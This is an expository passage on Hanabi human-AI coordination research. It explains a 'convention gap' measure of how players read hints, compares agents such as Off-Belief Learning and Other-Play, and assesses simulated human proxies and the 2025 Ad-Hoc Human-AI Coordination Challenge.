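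Full, an agent that interprets a person's hints as instructions, had a gap of +16.9 on its own plays. If Full used only what the game showed it, which the researchers could not verify, it must have learned more from people's hints than their literal content. Intentional played an uncertain card on only 4 of its 4,979 plays, and Outer on only 2 of 2,633. People probably gave these two agents the same kind of hints, but the agents waited for certainty, so their gaps of zero are not evidence of what people were trying to convey.

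### Cards that no hint had pointed to

The difference between human pairs and people with AI partners is sharpest on cards that no hint had pointed to.

| Hints that had pointed to the card | Human pairs: predicted failures | Human pairs: actual failures | Human pairs: gap | With an AI partner: predicted failures | With an AI partner: actual failures | With an AI partner: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
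| None | 68.5% | 22.3% | +46.2 | 72.2% | 84.3% | −12.2 |
| One | 41.1% | 5.5% | +35.6 | 48.9% | 24.2% | +24.7 |
| Two or more | 3.3% | 1.7% | +1.6 | 8.3% | 7.4% | +0.9 |

In human pairs, plays of cards that nobody had mentioned failed less than a third as often as the literal calculation predicted. With an AI partner, such plays failed more often than predicted. They made up only 5% of plays in both groups, but nearly a fifth of failed plays with AI partners.

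The partner's silence is a better explanation for a negative gap than careless gambling, whose odds the literal probability already takes into account. If a partner hints at playable cards first, a card it hasn't mentioned is less likely to be playable than the literal calculation assumes. Ana might play an unmentioned card because she has nothing better to do, even though Ben's silence about it is a reason not to. The results by partner partly fit this explanation. The gap on unmentioned cards was −14.5 with Intentional and −16.1 with Outer, and both intervals excluded zero. With Full it was −5.0, but the interval included zero, running from −7.6 to +7.3.

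Human pairs seem to have ways of telling a partner to play a card without hinting at it. For example, FireFlower discards a playable card as a signal, and a player who knows the signal can safely play a card that no hint has touched. Fukushima and colleagues mention that a habit of playing the newest card may be another. Of the unhinted cards that human pairs played, 78% also carried some negative information from hints to other cards, such as not being red, which the literal calculation takes into account. The failure rate of 22.3% is still high, so such signals either fail quite often or account for only some of the plays.

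Cards that exactly one hint had pointed to made up 65% of plays in human pairs and accounted for 23.2 of the 26.2 points in the overall gap. Such a card has a 41% chance of failing if the hint is read literally, but people brought this down to 5.5%. One likely contributor is the good-touch principle, players' convention of hinting only at cards the team will eventually want to play. The researchers note that this convention, the newest-card habit and inferences from the timing of a hint overlap with the practices that Sidji, Smith and Rogerson described.

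A gap can't be larger than the predicted failure rate, and unmentioned cards are much riskier than hinted ones, so their gap of +46.2 doesn't mean that people communicate best without hints. When the researchers compared only plays with more than a 40% chance of failing and gave each group the same spread of risk, the gap in human pairs was 43.8 for unmentioned cards and 54.9 for cards with one hint. Cards with two or more hints have tiny gaps because they are nearly always safe, which leaves little room for a gap.

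### Passing over the safest card

A player can't beat the literal prediction just by being cautious about which cards to play, because the prediction applies to the card actually played. To check what people's choices added, the researchers asked what would have happened on each play if the player had chosen the card in hand with the lowest literal failure probability.

In human pairs, the cards people played failed 5.3% of the time, while the safest card by the literal odds would have failed 15.6% of the time. The played cards did better even though they were riskier by those odds (31.4% against 27.1%). With Full, the played cards failed 14.4% of the time and the safest card would have failed 22.5% of the time. With Intentional the figures were 17.6% and 23.0%, and with Outer they were 34.4% and 35.8%, a difference that could be zero. People gained a good deal by considering more than the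 literal odds when their partner's hints had a purpose, but almost nothing with Outer.

These comparisons swap one card on one turn and keep the rest of the game the same. A player who always chose the safest card would have reached different situations, and a sensible partner would have adapted, so the figures don't predict the scores of a more cautious player.

The timing of hints also influenced which card people played. In a statistical model that accounted for the literal probabilities, each turn that passed after a hint cut a card's odds of being the one played by about 23% in human pairs and 32% with AI partners. People seem to treat a hint as a signal to play the card immediately. Yet human pairs did not simply play the most recently hinted card, which would have failed on 26.7% of their turns, five times the failure rate of the cards they chose. With Full, that rule would have failed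 17.2% of the time, not much worse than people's actual 14.4%. The simple rule was therefore mostly enough for players with AI partners, while human pairs chose more selectively.

### Off-Belief Learning by level

Off-Belief Learning agents can be used to check the method, because their training controls how far they look beyond literal content. They barely do so at level 1 and do so more at each higher level. If the gap responds to that kind of interpretation, it should be close to zero at level 1 and larger at higher levels. Fukushima and colleagues ran 1,000 self-play games at each of five levels, using agents that the developers had released.

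| Level | Literal failure probability | Plays that failed | Convention gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

Higher levels played cards that looked increasingly risky, but they failed less often than level 1. Level 5 came within five points of the human pairs. The researchers treat the pattern as supporting evidence because the theory behind the training doesn't require the gap to rise with each level, and they tested only one agent per level. The results do show that programs can have a large gap, even though rule-based pairs had a gap near zero.

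The gap here also depends on both partners, which an average can hide. When a level-1 agent played with a level-5 partner, its overall gap was +0.1. This average combined a gap of −19.5 on cards that had received no hint with small positive gaps on the other cards. The level-5 partner was evidently conveying information by not hinting at some cards, but the level-1 agent, which interprets hints literally, played them anyway. People had the same trouble with unhinted cards in the 2017 games, so an average gap near zero is weak evidence that two partners understand each other.

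The gap doesn't closely match people's preferences, either. In the 2025 experiment, levels 1, 2 and 4 were all among the highest-rated partners, though their gaps in self-play range from 1.6 to 19.9. People can apparently like a partner that sticks to the facts as much as one that implies a great deal. The most relevant gap for this comparison would be the one on people's own plays with each agent, which researchers could calculate if the 2025 game records were available.

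### Scores and gaps rank the games differently

The convention gap does not include the final score, and the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. The ranking of average scores also changes with the scoring method.

| Games | Strict scoring | Partial scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 18.5 | 20.3 |
| Pairs of rule-based agents | 10.7 | 11.7 |
| People with an AI partner | 7.2 | 12.1 |

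Under strict scoring, people with AI partners scored 3.5 points lower than pairs of rule-based agents. Under partial scoring they did about as well, scoring 0.4 points higher (interval −1.0 to +1.7). The result depends on the scoring because 57.4% of the games with people ended on the third misplay, compared with 26.0% of the games between rule-based agents.

The apparent tie at about 12 points also depends on including Flawed, a deliberately bad agent that lost 1,273 of its 1,300 games. The other 3,600 games between rule-based agents had no losses and average about 14.5 points under either scoring method, which is higher than the average for games with people even under partial scoring. The people in the 2017 experiment therefore scored less with their AI partners than competent rule-based agents did with one another, but the two sets of games used different agents, which limits this conclusion.

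People with AI partners had a gap of +16.4 despite these low scores, while the higher-scoring programs had a gap of about zero. A large gap means that a player's risky-looking plays succeeded more often than the odds implied, and it doesn't measure how well someone plays. Full's own plays had a gap of +16.9 and failed 15.4% of the time. Intentional's plays had a gap of zero and almost never failed, and people scored higher with Intentional (12.1 points under strict scoring) than with either of the other agents.

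The gap also doesn't show why people beat the odds. They may understand the partner's intentions, follow a fixed habit such as playing whatever was just hinted, or have learned over several games that this partner's hints are usually good. On hanab.live, players could also have picked up information from chat or a long pause before a move, which the logs would not show. Fukushima and colleagues propose experiments that swap partners partway through. If people kept playing hinted cards after a secret switch from Intentional to Outer, and began to misplay, that would suggest a habit. If they adjusted within a few turns, that would suggest learning about the particular partner.

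## Simulated people as a substitute for participants

Nobody has played with a newly built agent yet, so there are no human games or ratings to analyse. Many developers instead test it with human proxies, which are programs that learned from recorded human games and play in the person's place. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) traces the practice to a 2019 study of the cooperative video game Overcooked. In Hanabi, research groups kept their proxies and data private, so others couldn't repeat the tests. In 2025, the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, by Tin Dizdarević and colleagues, offered a shared set of proxies.

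### The case for proxies

Human trials are expensive for the amount of data they produce. In the 2022 trial with mixed players, each of the 56 participants signed up for 45 to 60 minutes, played one game with each partner and received a $40 or $80 gift card. Hu and colleagues had trouble recruiting enough people with good intentions, and lacked the resources to test the three parts of their method separately or to add more comparison agents. Each program's average score had a standard error of about 1.3 points. Cutting that to 0.4 would take about ten times as many participants and at least $22,000 in gift cards. A thousand games with a proxy would reduce it to about 0.3, even if the scores were just as spread out, and would take only computing time.

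Proxies also stay the same from one paper to the next, whereas each human trial recruited different people. If two agents play with the same proxies under the same rules, the difference in their scores comes from the agents and the luck of the shuffle, and averaging over a thousand games removes most of the luck. A proxy may be the only practical way for a developer to test whether a small change to an agent helped.

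### Building the 2025 proxies

Dizdarević and colleagues collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. They describe all the players as following the H-Group's conventions, though players mix these in different ways. They first trained clones, models that predict a player's next move from everything that player has seen. The two-player clones averaged about 19 points in self-play, but one lost 11% of its games and the other 18%. The three-player clones lost 76% and 66%. Clones are brittle because one odd move can lead to a situation that no recorded game contains, where the next prediction is likely to be worse.

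The researchers then improved the clones by reinforcement learning in self-play. Self-play on its own would have pulled them towards private signals, so the training also penalised them for moving away from the original clone. It minimised

(1 − λ) × L + λ × Σ p(m) ln [ p(m) / q(m) ],

where L is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, p(m) is the probability that the clone gives to move m, q(m) is the probability that the proxy gives to it, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The sum is zero when the two agree. If the clone favours one of two moves by 80% to 20%, an evenly split proxy incurs a penalty of 0.19, and a proxy with the opposite preference incurs 0.83.

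A separate experiment tested two-player agents with different values of λ. With λ at 0, the agent lost none of 5,000 self-play games, but it correctly predicted only 33% of people's moves in games it had not seen. With λ at 0.2, it predicted 63% and still lost no games. With λ at 0.7, it predicted 67%, about the same as the clone, but lost 113 games.

In self-play, the two finished two-player proxies (λ = 0.3 and 0.2) average 22.6 and 23.0 points and lose at most one game in a thousand. The two three-player proxies average 20.9 and 21.2 points.

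### Checking the likeness

The researchers checked in several ways whether the proxies still played like people, first by pairing them with clones. A three-player clone averaged 7.2 points with copies of itself and 18.9 with two proxies. An agent put through the same second stage without the penalty averaged 6.9 with two proxies. The proxies had therefore kept conventions that worked with the clones. But the clones are also imitations of people, trained on the same games, so this check can't reveal an error that both share.

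The second check used human games that the researchers had kept out of training. The two-player proxies chose the same move as the person 63% of the time, and the person's move was among their two most likely choices 82% of the time. This is the most direct evidence that the proxies play like people, but it covers only situations that people had reached together. A proxy playing with an unfamiliar agent will often face situations that neither partner in those games would have produced.

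The third check compared two averages. The first was how much players knew about the cards they played, counting colour and number as half each. It was 0.44 in the two-player human games and 0.43 and 0.44 for the proxies. The second was how often players gave a hint when they had a token, which was 47% for people and 45% and 48% for the proxies. These averages can't show much about conventions. A player who knows only the colour of each card they play and one who knows only its number both score 0.5 on the first measure, although they may completely misread each other.

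The researchers also annotated one proxy game move by move and judged that 88% of the moves followed the H-Group's conventions. They describe the mistakes as human-like. For example, a proxy passed over a playable blue 3 on three of its turns after its partner had hinted at it.

None of these checks involved a person playing with a proxy, which the researchers leave to future work.

### Controlled access

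Developers could easily overfit to proxies they had on their own computers, so the researchers keep the proxies on a server, where an agent receives only the information a player would have. Developers register an evaluation in advance and get a key for a single run of 1,000 games in each player setting. The results go on a public leaderboard. The researchers deliberately released only 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games for training, to encourage methods that need little human data.

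This arrangement prevents a developer from trying fifty versions and reporting the luckiest. It also prevents outsiders from examining the proxies closely, and a developer who wants to test every small change needs another proxy.

### How the agents scored

The table gives the two-player results under strict scoring. A median well above the mean points to many lost games.

| Tested agent | Mean score with the proxies | Median |
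|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.0 | 22 |
| Best response to a clone of the released games | 19.4 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.0 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.9 | 19 |
| Clone of the released games, improved by regularised self-play | 12.8 | 15 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.2 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given conventions | 9.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, rules only | 5.4 | 0 |
| Clone of the released games | 2.1 | 0 |
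| The proxies with each other, for comparison | 22.8 | 23 |

Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with many self-play agents, including earlier, weaker versions of those agents. Off-Belief Learning, the top-scoring method, used no human data. The researchers conclude that existing methods make poor use of small sets of human games.

The challenge also has an optional test in which agents predict people's moves. Of the tested agents, the clone of the released games predicted moves best, although it was the worst partner. The best response to that clone was the second-best partner and predicted moves very badly. An agent can evidently cooperate with people without playing like them, so the two abilities need separate tests.

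DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no training on Hanabi, received the rules and the state of the game in words. Adding a description of basic H-Group conventions raised its two-player average by 4.5 points. Even with the conventions, its median score was 0, so it lost at least half its games. The games it finished must have averaged about 20 points or more, so its main problem was losing lives. In the three-player game, it averaged 14.6 points with the conventions and 14.4 without them, the best results of any agent tested, though Off-Belief Learning was not among them.

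These figures are weak evidence about language models in general. DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games in each condition, against 1,000 for the other agents. The rules prompt printed in the paper also gives the team 3 hint tokens and 8 lives instead of 8 and 3, although it has the right numbers elsewhere. DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* has since covered 17 language models, but they played only with other language models, not with human proxies.

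### Agreement with results from people

Only the 2022 paper by Hu and colleagues seems to report scores for the same agent with both a simulated person and real people. The simpler of its two agents, the best response to a clone, averaged 23.2 points with that clone, 16.7 with the 56 mixed participants, and 21.2 with experts over repeated games. The score with the clone therefore overestimated the score with mixed participants by 6.5 points and the score with experts by 2 points.

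This is a hard test for a proxy, because the agent had trained with the same clone and could exploit its quirks. Hu and colleagues suspected overfitting when they saw the score. The 2025 challenge avoids this problem by keeping its proxies out of training, so its scores may be closer to those with people. The other agent in the 2022 paper averaged about 23 with its own simulated partners before the researchers added search during play, so the two agents' simulated scores hardly differed. The games with people did not show a clear difference either.

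Proxies do better at ranking methods that differ a lot. Off-Belief Learning outscored Other-Play when paired with a clone of human play and later, in the experiment by Siu and colleagues, when paired with people. The 2025 proxies give the same order, with 21.0 for Off-Belief Learning and 13.9 for Other-Play. Siu and colleagues also measured cross-play with a mixed pool of other programs, which gave the opposite order, 13.5 against 16.4. This is the best evidence so far for using simulated people in place of participants, though it covers only one pair of methods, and the Other-Play agents came from different training runs.

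The absolute scores are less dependable because they vary with the proxy. Hu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that methods without human data, including Off-Belief Learning, score about 16 points with a clone similar to theirs. The level-4 agent scores 21.0 with the 2025 proxies. Hu and colleagues' clone learned from unfiltered Board Game Arena games that averaged 15.9 points, whereas the hanab.live games behind the 2025 proxies averaged 23.1. Reinforcement learning also made the newer proxies much less likely to lose. A score with a proxy is best read as a score with a particular community's style of play.

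### Conventions a clone may lose

Even within its own community, a clone may miss the rarer habits. Fukushima and Puphal studied the finesse, a convention in which a player hints at one card to get the partner to play another from a hand position both know beforehand. In human pairs on hanab.live, unhinted cards played straight after a colour hint to another card had a 69.6% chance of failing based on the literal meaning of the hints, but only 5.7% failed.

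Fukushima and Puphal trained their own clone on 1,700 of the challenge's released games. It could not finish a game with a copy of itself, so they measured its plays alongside a level-5 Off-Belief Learning agent. The clone had a gap of +59.9 points on the most common convention, playing a card the partner has just hinted by colour. On plays that followed a colour hint to a different card, its gap was −5.7, compared with +61.3 for people. But clones of level-5 agents trained on 20,000 games closely matched the originals.

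The low figure may partly reflect the choice of partner. Level-5 agents hardly ever use finesses, so a clone that had learned to respond to them would, like a person, fail when it treated a level-5 hint as one. The challenge's proxies also learned from about 60 times as many games and may have kept the habit of responding to finesses. However, their second stage of training could have weakened it, because the penalty for deviating from the clone is averaged over all moves and these plays are rare. The developers could find out by calculating the convention gap for games between their proxies.

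### What a proxy cannot measure

Testing an agent with a proxy measures how many points the agent scores with partners who share the conventions in the proxy's training data. The 2025 proxies represent strong players. Their self-play averages are close to the 23.1 points that experts scored with other experts in a 2022 trial, where beginners averaged 9.1 with experts. An agent could therefore do very well in the challenge but confuse most people who own the game.

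The training data also leave out games lost on the third misplay. Those games would count as 0, and the lowest two-player score in the data is 1. About a fifth of the human pairs' games that Fukushima and colleagues took from the same site ended on a third misplay. The proxies were therefore trained on very little of what people do when a partnership is failing, which is the situation an unfamiliar agent is most likely to create.

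Dizdarević and colleagues point out that their proxies remember the whole game, so an unexpected move can change how they respond to later ones. The proxies can therefore adapt somewhat within a game, but they learned to do so from partners who shared their conventions, and nobody has compared this with how people adjust to a stranger. The proxies also carry nothing over from one game to the next. A person who has misread an agent twice may work out its habits by the fifth game, while a proxy will keep making the same mistakes however many games it plays.

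A simulated player can't report whether it trusts an agent or finds it frustrating. It also won't stop trying, as some participants did when they played with the Other-Play agent in 2021. Developers could train a second program to predict ratings, but they would need many rated games to train it on. Scores can't replace ratings, because even the points people scored with an agent were a poor guide to how they rated it.
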